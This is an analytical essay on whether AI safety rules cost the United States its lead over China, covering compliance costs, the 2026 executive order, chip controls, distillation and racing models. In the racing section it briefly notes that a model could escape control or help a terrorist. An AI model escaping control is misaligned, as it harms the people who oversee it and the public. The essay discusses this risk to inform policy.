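Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has made the best-known estimate of what American safety rules would cost. He estimated that testing GPT-6 would cost $25 million. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already run such tests, spend $5 million and $15 million a year, then rounded the total up because large companies pay higher salaries. When he asked people who work at AI companies whether this seemed right, they told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, about 1% of training costs.

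Alexander added another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which safety advocates are likely to ask for next. If America could train a model ten times bigger than China's best before these rules, it could train one about 9.8 times bigger afterwards. By the formula above, the difference is three days, while Alexander's own rule of thumb gives three to six.

Alexander considers the possibility that his estimate is ten times too low and that there will be ten such rules. The rules would then double the cost of training, so a company with a fixed budget could afford half as much. He accepts that the resulting delay, about three and a quarter months, could decide a close race.

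Rohit Krishnan replied to Alexander in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He agrees with most of Alexander's premises, but he doesn't think the cost of a rule can be measured by the budget of the people who carry it out. About 2,000 of Facebook's roughly 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, and Krishnan thinks they strain the business far more than that share suggests, because everybody else has to wait for them and work around them. He expects safety rules to have the same effect on an AI company, and to discourage some of the young engineers it wants to hire from joining.

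This is a good objection, because slower research puts a company further behind every year, while using compute on tests sets it back only once. A company that uses 2% of its compute on tests falls three days behind and stays there. A company whose researchers all work 2% more slowly falls behind by about a week every year. If rules slowed all the work by 20%, the company would lose almost two and a half months a year, and a seven-month lead would be gone in about three years. So it matters a lot whether friction slows research by about 2% or about 20%, and Krishnan doesn't give a figure. The people Alexander asked did include delay in their 1%, but that was also a guess. The Facebook comparison is imperfect too, because Facebook's lawyers deal with every law that touches a company with billions of users, while SB 53 concerns the few teams that train and test frontier models.

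Krishnan's second worry is that regulation only ever grows. His examples are financial rules after 2008, aviation security after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and the Food and Drug Administration. Alexander uses the aviation example to argue for modest rules now. He thinks a small AI accident could lead to the same kind of panic, and that such rules might prevent both the accident and the overreaction. If early rules halve the chance of a catastrophe in the near future, he thinks they are worth 1% of training costs. Both arguments can be right, because modest rules might grow into heavy ones without an accident, and an accident might produce heavy rules where there had been none.

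Alexander also thinks the rules might speed America up relative to China. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect their models from theft, and chips that report their location would make smuggling harder. Krishnan answers that companies already guard their models closely because the models are worth billions, and that Chinese progress doesn't seem to come from stolen models.

Neither Alexander nor Krishnan had a company's accounts to work from, and Alexander wrote in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic has since released Mythos Preview and Fable 5 with the law in force, so its duties are compatible with rapid progress, though the releases alone can't show whether the law delayed them by a week. The European Union's AI Act is best known for its fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, but these apply to companies that break the rules and are little guide to how much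 time compliance takes. Each company that falls under these laws knows how many people work on compliance and how many days that work has delayed its releases. Figures like these, checked by an outsider, would be better evidence than Alexander's estimate or Krishnan's analogy.

For comparison, Alexander cites an Institute for Progress calculation that selling China the chips the administration was then considering would cut America's compute advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about two. Even a fall from ten to two would set America back about seven and a half months by the formula, some 80 times as long as a 2% compliance cost would. Alexander points out that Sacks cited the race with China to oppose safety regulation while working to loosen chip controls. Krishnan accepts that much of the reasoning on that side is motivated.

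### Small firms and fifty states

The rules Krishnan fears most are mostly not about frontier safety. Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers any school, hospital or business that uses AI to make decisions about people. Alexander summarises its requirements as a yearly assessment of possible discrimination, a notice to everyone affected, and a chance to appeal. The law hardly affects the training of frontier models, but it can delay adoption by making a small organisation hesitate to use AI at all.

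Such duties weigh most on small firms, because an assessment costs them nearly as much as it costs large ones. If an assessment cost $20,000, a national bank could easily pay, but a clinic that hoped to save $15,000 a year by using the software would give up on it. Alexander, who thinks frontier safety rules impose almost no burden, agrees that laws like Colorado's could leave some markets to one big company with good lawyers. SB 53 avoids this problem by applying only to the largest developers.

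State laws also differ from one another. Krishnan lists a Washington bill on deepfakes, a California law on disclosing training data and a Utah rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser add New York City's audits of hiring software and laws in California and New York on companion chatbots, among others. A company that sells AI products nationally needs legal advice on each of these, which is again a bigger burden for a small company. But most of these laws concern finished products, so they can delay a launch in one state without slowing research.

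The state laws on frontier models have more in common. California and Illinois both require companies to report incidents, and a company can presumably reuse much of one state's safety policy in another. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who later joined OpenAI, has proposed a federal law to override the state ones. By Alexander's account, it covers the same few topics as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so it would address objections to a patchwork of state laws while keeping the safety duties.

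### The executive order of June 2026

After the alarm over Mythos Preview, the White House drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity in May 2026. The draft mostly concerned the government's own defences, but it also included a voluntary scheme in which a developer could show the government its most powerful models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days instead, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

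Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May in front of the heads of the leading AI companies. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way. Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). He reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement, slow American companies down and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he didn't "want to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead".

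Semafor reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had also helped persuade the White House, although Musk publicly denied it, according to PYMNTS. Both men run companies that build AI models. Semafor also reported that OpenAI, which competes with both companies, supported the order. China may not have been the whole reason, as one source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation".

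Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that cut the 90 days to 30 and gave the commerce secretary a role in the consultations. BGR found no other notable difference in this part of the order. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credited Sacks with shortening the window and keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

The China argument thus cut the maximum from 90 days to 30, but no company had to accept either limit. Under the May draft, a developer could have offered the government 20 days, or none. The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeats the draft's clause that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing. Many reports described the 30 days as the time before public release, but in the text they come before the developer shares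 the model with "other trusted partners". The public may wait longer, depending on how long the company lets those partners use the model first.

Frazier and Rozenshtein favoured the order but took the 90-day delay seriously, because a company that takes part releases later than one that doesn't. They also doubted whether the government had enough staff, and cited a recent stretch in which companies released six models in three months. At that rate, testers would have had six models to test at any time under a 90-day window, two under a 30-day window, and about one under the 14 days that industry wanted. A shorter window gives testers less time with each model but also shortens the queue, and a long queue could have made companies wait more than 90 days.

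Cancelling a review scheme doesn't prevent the government from delaying a model. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without a settled process, officials would intervene case by case. The Commerce Department banned foreign users from Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the government had never applied export controls to an AI model. It had reversed the ban by 1 July, but by then it had also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Because Fable 5 was already on sale, the interruption harmed Anthropic's customers more than a month of testing before launch would have.

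Officials finished the details of the voluntary scheme in August. The White House had still not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This made it hard for outsiders to judge how much time the reviews were taking.

### China's own rules

China has more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI, although the speed argument tends to assume that Chinese companies work without rules. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) calls these regulations the most extensive and burdensome in the world over the past four years. Sheehan studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The government began in 2021 with algorithms that recommend content, then regulated deepfakes, and in 2023 regulated generative AI, which produces text and images.

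The 2023 regulation is a demanding release rule. Before offering a model to the public, a company must register it and ask it thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. The model must give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time, and the company must screen its training data in a similar way. Some companies initially waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. By the end of 2025, more than 700 models had completed the process, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

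During the same years Chinese companies came closer to American ones, even though they had to wait months for approval at the start. They have stayed months behind on Epoch AI's index, so Sheehan's claim that they largely caught up is too strong. He attributes their progress to capital, researchers and computing power, not to regulation. He adds that Chinese officials kept the burden down by issuing narrow rules one at a time, leaving details to technical standards that companies helped to write, and learning about the technology through frequent meetings with developers.

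China's experience is good evidence against the claim that any binding rule before release must make a country fall behind the frontier. It doesn't show that the rules caused no delay, because nobody knows how close to the frontier Chinese companies would have come without them. Chinese companies could also learn from American models, which made it easier for them to make up lost time than it would be for a leader. And the rules mostly cover a model's output to the public, leaving companies free to train whatever they like in the meantime. A country could copy China's approval process without much effect on capability, but a limit on compute could still do it great harm.

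Beijing has restricted its companies' compute for reasons unrelated to safety. After Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying it to build demand for Chinese chips, even though the H200 was better than any of them. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China is not putting the pursuit of the most powerful AI above everything else. The policy may have delayed Chinese developers more than the censorship tests did. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware did not include Chinese regulation among its reasons for expecting the gap to widen.

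### Europe

Opponents of regulation more often point to Europe, which has strict laws and almost no frontier developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who want more regulation in the United States, concede that Europe shows the danger of regulating too much, but add that European companies also find it hard to raise venture capital.

The timing makes it hard to blame the AI Act in particular. It entered into force in 2024. Its transparency duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the power to enforce its safety duties for the most capable models began only in August 2026. American companies had already built every frontier model since 2023. But the European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, and some investors may have stayed away because they expected it. Older European laws, such as those on data protection, may also have discouraged companies long before there were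 rules for AI.

The Act also applies to any model sold in the European Union, so OpenAI and Anthropic have to meet the same duties as a European competitor. Those duties have not visibly held the American companies back, which suggests they are not heavy enough on their own to keep a company away from the frontier. But a European start-up has less money to cover the cost of complying, so the same duty could be a nuisance for OpenAI and a serious obstacle for a firm with 50 employees.

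China had stricter rules than Europe for most of this period and did far better, so strictness alone can't explain the difference. The two also differ in capital, computing power and the size of their technology companies, and Epoch AI considers compute the most important factor in who stays near the frontier. A better way to isolate the effect of a law would be to compare the dates on which one company released the same model in Europe and in the United States. The company's money, staff and chips would be the same in both places, so any gap would measure how long European rules delay a release.

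## What rivals do when the leader slows

A rule that delays American developers by three months brings China three months closer only if Chinese developers keep going at their usual speed, as the speed argument assumes. But some of their speed comes from following close behind American companies, and they will have less to follow if those companies release less new work.

ChinaTalk says a company is "drafting" when it makes progress more cheaply because someone else is ahead. The term comes from cycling, where a rider just behind another keeps pace with far less effort.

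### How followers draft

Knowing that a method works helps a follower reproduce it. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team with little public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Some of the companies that followed OpenAI's o1 with their own reasoning models used several times less training compute. Methods also spread when researchers gossip and change jobs. But the leader learns from followers too, since American companies study Chinese papers. And even a follower that understood a new method on the day it came out might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods could make up for having a tenth of the compute.

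Followers also pay less for training material. Frontier companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and training environments (sets of tasks a model can practise on). Months later, sellers often offer the same material to more buyers at a much lower price. In a ChinaTalk thought experiment, one of two identical labs waits and buys at a tenth of the price. It gets the same training and can spend the savings elsewhere.

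Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, replaces some of the most expensive work. Companies routinely distill their own models to make small versions that are cheap to run. A company that distills a competitor's model benefits from the competitor's reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own best model, and the small model's score on a well-known mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

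A thief who stole a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it up, would have the model itself.

Rented and smuggled American chips also help Chinese companies keep up, and they would remain available and just as useful if American labs slowed down or stopped work. If a rule made American companies use fewer chips, Chinese companies might even be able to rent more.

### The accusations

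On 12 February 2026 OpenAI accused Chinese companies of distilling its models, and Anthropic made the same accusation on 23 February, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. On 23 April the White House science office alleged "industrial-scale campaigns". Anthropic's first report covered about 16 million exchanges between Claude and accounts it linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September Anthropic was reporting nearly 200 million exchanges. It attributed 151 million of those, over three months, to Alibaba, according to 80,000 Hours.

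These are accusations by companies against their competitors, and the companies hold most of the evidence. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a Chinese academic reply, calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique". This defends the practice but is not evidence that Chinese companies avoid using it on American models.

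Remarks by people who work on AI in China are harder to dismiss, because they have no reason to flatter Anthropic. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Zhang reportedly argued that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead. The ban may also have been meant to avoid trouble with the White House. A researcher at Fudan has urged Chinese companies to break free of their "reliance on shortcuts", according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank.

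### What distillation is worth

The most widely used estimate, from the Institute for Progress, is that compute alone should put America 13 months ahead, and that distillation lets rivals make up about six and a half of those months.

The institute calibrated this partly on experiments in which DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 scored 71.5% on the GPQA science questions, while the largest model trained this way scored 62.1% and the smallest 33.8%. Epoch AI compared these models with others of similar ability and found that distillation had cut the compute needed for a given GPQA score severalfold, and for a given score on a mathematics test a hundredfold or more.

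The size of the saving therefore depends heavily on the test. The institute's estimate of six and a half months corresponds to distillation being worth four times the compute. At twice the compute, distillation would recover a little over three months, and at eight times, nearly ten. Epoch AI looked for savings that hold across many tests and tentatively concluded that they are "several-fold", which is consistent with four but also with three or six. It relied partly on the same R1 experiments, so the two estimates aren't independent. Saif Khan, a former official who worked on export controls, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, but his think tank is affiliated with the Institute for Progress, so his view isn't independent confirmation either.

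Cleanly measuring how much copied data helps Chinese models would require training the same model twice, once with the data and once without. CNAS points out that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that outsiders can't get the data. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question. Chinese models do better on coding tests than on abstract puzzles, but that could be because coding is easier to copy or because Chinese companies care more about it.

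The estimate appears to match the observed gap, since 13 months minus six and a half leaves six and a half, close to Epoch AI's average of seven. But if the true lead is nine months, as ChinaTalk estimates, Chinese companies have recovered only four of the 13 months. ChinaTalk also suspects that all forms of drafting together are worth more than six and a half months. For both of ChinaTalk's claims to be true, compute alone would have to give America a lead of more than 15 months.

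### If the leader limits its own compute

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, a rule limits what companies can put into their research, such as compute or AI that automates it.

Suppose that a rule takes away half of the American labs' compute. Their advantage over Chinese labs falls from 16 times to eight, and the lead from compute alone falls from 13 months to a little under ten. Chinese labs then win some of that back by distillation, and there are two ways to estimate how much:

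- If distillation is always worth four times the compute, the effective ratio is two and the lead is a little over three months.
- If distillation recovers half of whatever lead there is, nearly five months are left.

The second assumption is more favorable to a slowdown, and it is somewhat plausible because copying becomes less useful as the follower gets closer to the model it is copying. But if the first is right, a rule that took three-quarters of America's compute would wipe out the lead. Both calculations also leave out the damage to research, which grows each year the cut lasts.

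Copying matters most if the leader stops altogether. Suppose American companies froze their work but kept selling their newest models. Chinese companies could go on copying those models and, on the institute's figures, would catch up after about six and a half months. To go further they would have to rely on their own compute, which alone would take them 13 months from the freeze to reach the same point. So they might spend half a year roughly level with the American models before passing them. They would probably pass them sooner than that, because a distilled model is a good starting point for a company's own reinforcement learning. But Zhang's argument that copying is a poor way to overtake applies here too, and the speed argument is about being overtaken.

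### If the leader holds models back

In ChinaTalk's other case, companies keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model. Followers can't distil a model until they can use it. If distillation and other forms of drafting are worth about six months to Chinese companies, and American companies hold their models for an extra six months, then Chinese companies get new models to learn from about six months later, and the balance might hardly change.

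The outcome depends on how much the followers rely on copying. The table assumes a seven-month lead and, for simplicity, ignores the time that companies already keep models to themselves.

| | Lead between released models | Lead between the best models each side has built |
|---|---|---|
| No extra hold | 7 months | 7 months |
| Six-month hold, followers depend entirely on copying | 7 months | 13 months |
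| Six-month hold, followers copy nothing | 1 month | 7 months |

Chinese companies are between the two extremes. A hold would therefore leave the true lead unchanged or lengthen it, while the public lead would shrink by up to six months. ChinaTalk suggests pairing holds with limits on compute, so that the months gained from the limits could offset those lost to the holds.

If leading developers held back new models, followers could keep learning for a while from the models already on sale. To work, the hold would also have to cover every American frontier developer. When Anthropic and OpenAI made their models harder to distil, Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. The longer a company keeps a model unreleased, the more a rival would gain by stealing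 it.

### Reasons to expect less from a slowdown

Distillation may matter less than the estimates suggest. It gives a model a head start, but much of the improvement comes later, when the model practises on problems with checkable answers and learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek showed early on that it could train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, without copied examples, though less efficiently. China also has plenty of experts who could write worked solutions, as American companies pay people to do. CNAS counters that China's industry for this kind of data is underdeveloped, which suggests that its companies depend on copying. But the industry may be underdeveloped because copying was cheaper, and if so, it would grow if copying became hard. Distillation and reinforcement learning also overlap, because a stronger model can mark a weaker model's attempts.

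If Chinese companies gain only two or three months by drafting behind the leader, a hold would still leave the true lead intact, but a halt would let them overtake much sooner.

New safeguards may already have made it harder for rivals to learn from American models through distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI's testers used to recover its models' hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in under 1%. Both companies have an interest in reporting success, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk says hiding a model's reasoning protects coding ability less well, because customers can still see the finished code. But if the figures are roughly right and the effect lasts, Chinese companies will fall back towards 13 months behind. American companies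 would then have a longer lead to use, but a hold would no longer set their rivals back, because the safeguards would already have added those six months.

Followers also keep their own researchers and chips. DeepSeek has produced widely admired methods for running models with less compute. But its researchers were partly following OpenAI. A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

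Slowing down is riskiest for the leader as AI nears recursive self-improvement. Every estimate above comes from years in which AI did little to speed up AI research. Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to pull further ahead once AI does more of that research, because they can put more copies of better models to work on it. A leader that slowed down at that point would give up this extra lead as well as the months it lost.

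Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and stops for a year just before AI research takes off. The follower reaches the same point in month seven, and AI then doubles the speed of its research. In the remaining five months, it makes ten months of progress at the old rate. The follower might have too little compute to achieve that doubling, and the leader could resume as soon as it saw the follower catching up. Still, drafting makes it fairly safe to slow down while AI contributes little to research, and much less safe to slow down when Amodei most wants to.

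### Controls on chips

A country can also protect its lead by slowing its rivals instead of speeding up. Since October 2022, the United States has banned exports to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, according to CFR. Chinese industry hasn't replaced the lost supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could be around 1% by 2028.

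Smuggling has undone much of the effect of US chip export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. American officials say DeepSeek trained its V4 model on smuggled chips, according to CFR. But enforcement can reduce smuggling. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government started requiring permits for chip exports. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours.

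American policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026 the government opened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, just as Congress was growing more interested in cutting off the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that this sent mixed signals about what the United States wants. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, sales of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying them, which for now protects the American lead.

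Nvidia loses sales in China because of these controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The argument is reasonable, though it also serves Nvidia's interests. The loss to the United States as a whole is smaller while chips are scarce. American companies can't get enough chips, according to CNAS (2026), so another buyer will usually take those that Nvidia can't sell to China.

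### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department closed, at least on paper, the largest remaining gap in the controls, which was the renting of chips abroad. Most of the rented chips were in Malaysia and Singapore. In one case, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with training data on hard drives in their suitcases, planning to train a model there and take it home.

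The new rule requires suppliers to get a licence to provide chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies more compute than about 750 H100s. Operators that already exceed that amount have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American buyers.

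Rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute and about a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The six months in the title measure how much later China will have a given amount of compute, not how much later it will have a given model. The delay in capability is shorter because companies get more out of their chips every year as their methods improve. If China lost the whole third, the American lead would grow by an estimated two months or slightly less.

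Individual companies could be slowed much more than that. Moonshot trains mainly on rented chips and prefers foreign providers. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that if Moonshot loses all its foreign providers, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model in November. One source blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. These accounts are anonymous, and a Chinese company may have its own reasons for blaming Washington for delays. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, openly told analysts that the company would train its models more slowly, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

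ChinaTalk is most uncertain about how much of the rented compute the rule will stop. Every additional ten percentage points blocked would delay Chinese compute by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028. The rule exempts chips used only to recommend content, which could become a large loophole if officials read the exemption loosely. The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could try to rent in Virginia instead. Middlemen could also rent chips on behalf of Chinese companies, and it is unclear how firmly the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

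Other countries bear some of the burden. Data centres in Asia now have more capacity than they can rent out, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Tom's Hardware. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries on the list.

### Guarding the models

Companies must do much of the work of defending against distillation themselves. Anthropic has begun charging for requests that its models refuse as suspected distillation, and its new measures might reduce its revenue by 5% to 7%. It is also hard for one company to detect a whole campaign, because a distiller can spread its questions over several American providers, and privacy promises and legal limits stop those providers from pooling what they know. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish foreign companies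 that extract American models' abilities. Even an effective law wouldn't fully solve the problem, because once one Chinese company has distilled a model, others can distil from that company. This is easy because many Chinese models are open-weight.

The case for guarding weights is simpler, because a stolen model would close the whole gap at once, while distillation narrows it gradually and imperfectly. CNAS says American companies have invested heavily in defences against hackers and disloyal employees, but outsiders have little evidence of how well these would hold up against a government. The other controls also make theft more tempting. ChinaTalk expects that Chinese labs that can't rent enough chips may try harder to steal weights, and a company that holds models back has more worth stealing. Any country that plans to slow down while relying on such controls needs strong security first.

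### How China responds

China has retaliated against chip controls before. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened them, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. It suspended the ban in 2025.

China's longer-term response is to stop relying on American technology. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction, and Z.ai is also working with Huawei. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers have every incentive to build a fully self-reliant chip industry. Progress is slow. CXMT, China's main maker of advanced memory, has begun producing a type that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of that output is usable.

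China could also make better use of the chips it has. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers the problem from a Chinese planner's position and predicts that Beijing will gather chips into clusters of 100,000 or more, so that at least one lab could nearly match the American labs. This would not help the other Chinese labs, but the argument for speed depends on only one rival getting ahead.

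Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis thinks restricting China won't be enough to keep the United States ahead, and wants it to invest more in talent, compute and infrastructure. Supporters of controls reply that the current ones don't go far enough. In ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, Khan proposes ending exports of the older chipmaking machines that China can still buy. Khan's think tank, an advocate of the policy, projects that China would then make about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s.

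Kyle Chan told VOA that the gap between Chinese and American models will probably widen in the near term, but that China's shift to domestic chips could later make its AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, the United States will have less control over how long its lead lasts, and slowing down alone will be riskier than it is now.

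## How racing reduces safety

Chip controls and better security can lengthen a lead, but a longer lead makes AI safer only if whoever holds it uses some of it for safety work. Racing dynamics, the pressure on competitors to cut safety effort because it takes time, make that less likely. Economists and philosophers have modeled this pressure mathematically. Most of the numbers in their models are invented, so the models can't predict what a real company will do, but they help to work out how much a lead can improve safety and what uses up the lead.

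### A leader and a follower

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

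A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI first, a losing team values that at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen its safety level s, the follower can do one of two things:

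- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, so this is worth (1 − e)s to the follower.
- It can overtake. To make up the gap it must choose a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ.

The follower gives up racing when

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants its own AI to work, so it takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. It chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

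With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can set its safety level at 0.4 and still win. The follower would have to set its own below 0.2 to win, and it has no reason to do so because it already gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by losing. If enmity rises to 1, the follower gets nothing by losing and will take almost any risk to win. The leader must then cut its safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead, which raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%.

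A longer lead does let the leader put more into safety, which partly supports the argument for speed, but doubling enmity cancels out a doubled lead. The calculation uses the follower's enmity, so if the United States is ahead, how safely it can proceed depends on how much China fears an American victory. A White House strategy that announces a race for "global dominance" gives China more to fear. Enmity can be rational, though. If a rival's victory really would be as bad as a disaster, a team that is behind is right to take big risks to prevent it.

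*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, suggests that even a long lead may not help against a very hostile rival. In the model, when hostility is only moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), reports that the same line of work found that a larger gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high. A state that is far behind and dreads losing may see the risky technology as its only chance.

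### More teams, more information

Adding teams usually makes the race in *Racing to the Precipice* more dangerous. Suppose each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1), and the strongest possible team leads the weakest by exactly as much as a team would give up by being completely safe. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 out of 1, and five teams each choose 0.2. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. But when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety, extra teams can make the race safer, because the winner is then likely to be a very capable team that had little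 need to take risks.

These figures also show that knowledge can increase the risk. Two teams that know nothing face a 50% chance of disaster, compared with 67% if they know everything. A team has a stronger reason to cut corners when it can see a rival just behind it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this depends on how much luck there is in the race. In the original model the highest score always wins. They gave the team with the lower score a chance too, so that a team whose score is higher by d wins with probability

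1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m measures how decisive the race is. If a team is ahead by 0.2, it wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 98% of the time when m is 20. As m rises, cutting corners brings a surer reward, and the race generally becomes more dangerous. In a very decisive race, public knowledge of each side's capability is more dangerous than secrecy, as Armstrong and colleagues had found for bitter enemies. In a less decisive one it is safer, because sides that discover they are far apart stop competing so hard. In one of their examples the switch comes at about m = 6.

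They also looked at races in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, for instance because both sides run risky tests along the way. In these races both sides are less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. This version fits AI better than the original assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, because a second company's model can escape control or help a terrorist as easily as the first company's.

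One of the main disagreements is whether AI is a decisive race. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement to give the first company an unbeatable position is describing a large m. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, points out that AI might instead be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead of each other indefinitely. It also notes that being second has advantages, such as free use of the leader's research. Drafting is a strong example of this, and the more a follower gains by it, the weaker the reason to take risks to be first.

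### When a safety rule helps

A rule against careless development can help, have no effect or do harm, depending on how dangerous carelessness is and how much time it saves. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models when each of these happens. In the model, a careless company develops AI v times as fast as a careful one, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has won. The model assumes that the race is short and that the final prize is much larger than any profit along the way.

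If the prize is worth 1 per unit of the time a careful company would take to win it, two careful companies that split it each get 1/2 per unit of time. Two careless companies work v times as fast but lose the prize with probability p, so each gets (1 − p)v/2 on average. These payoffs are equal when p = 1 − 1/v, and at any higher risk both companies would be better off if both were careful.

But a careless company that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, worth (1 − p)v, and the careful one gets nothing. Han and colleagues assume that companies copy whatever has worked for others. Carelessness then spreads whenever p is below 1 − 1/(3v). If careless companies are 1.5 times as fast, there are three zones:

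| Risk of a setback | What companies do | Effect of a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cut corners, and profit from it as a group | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Cut corners, and lose by it as a group | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Take care anyway | None |

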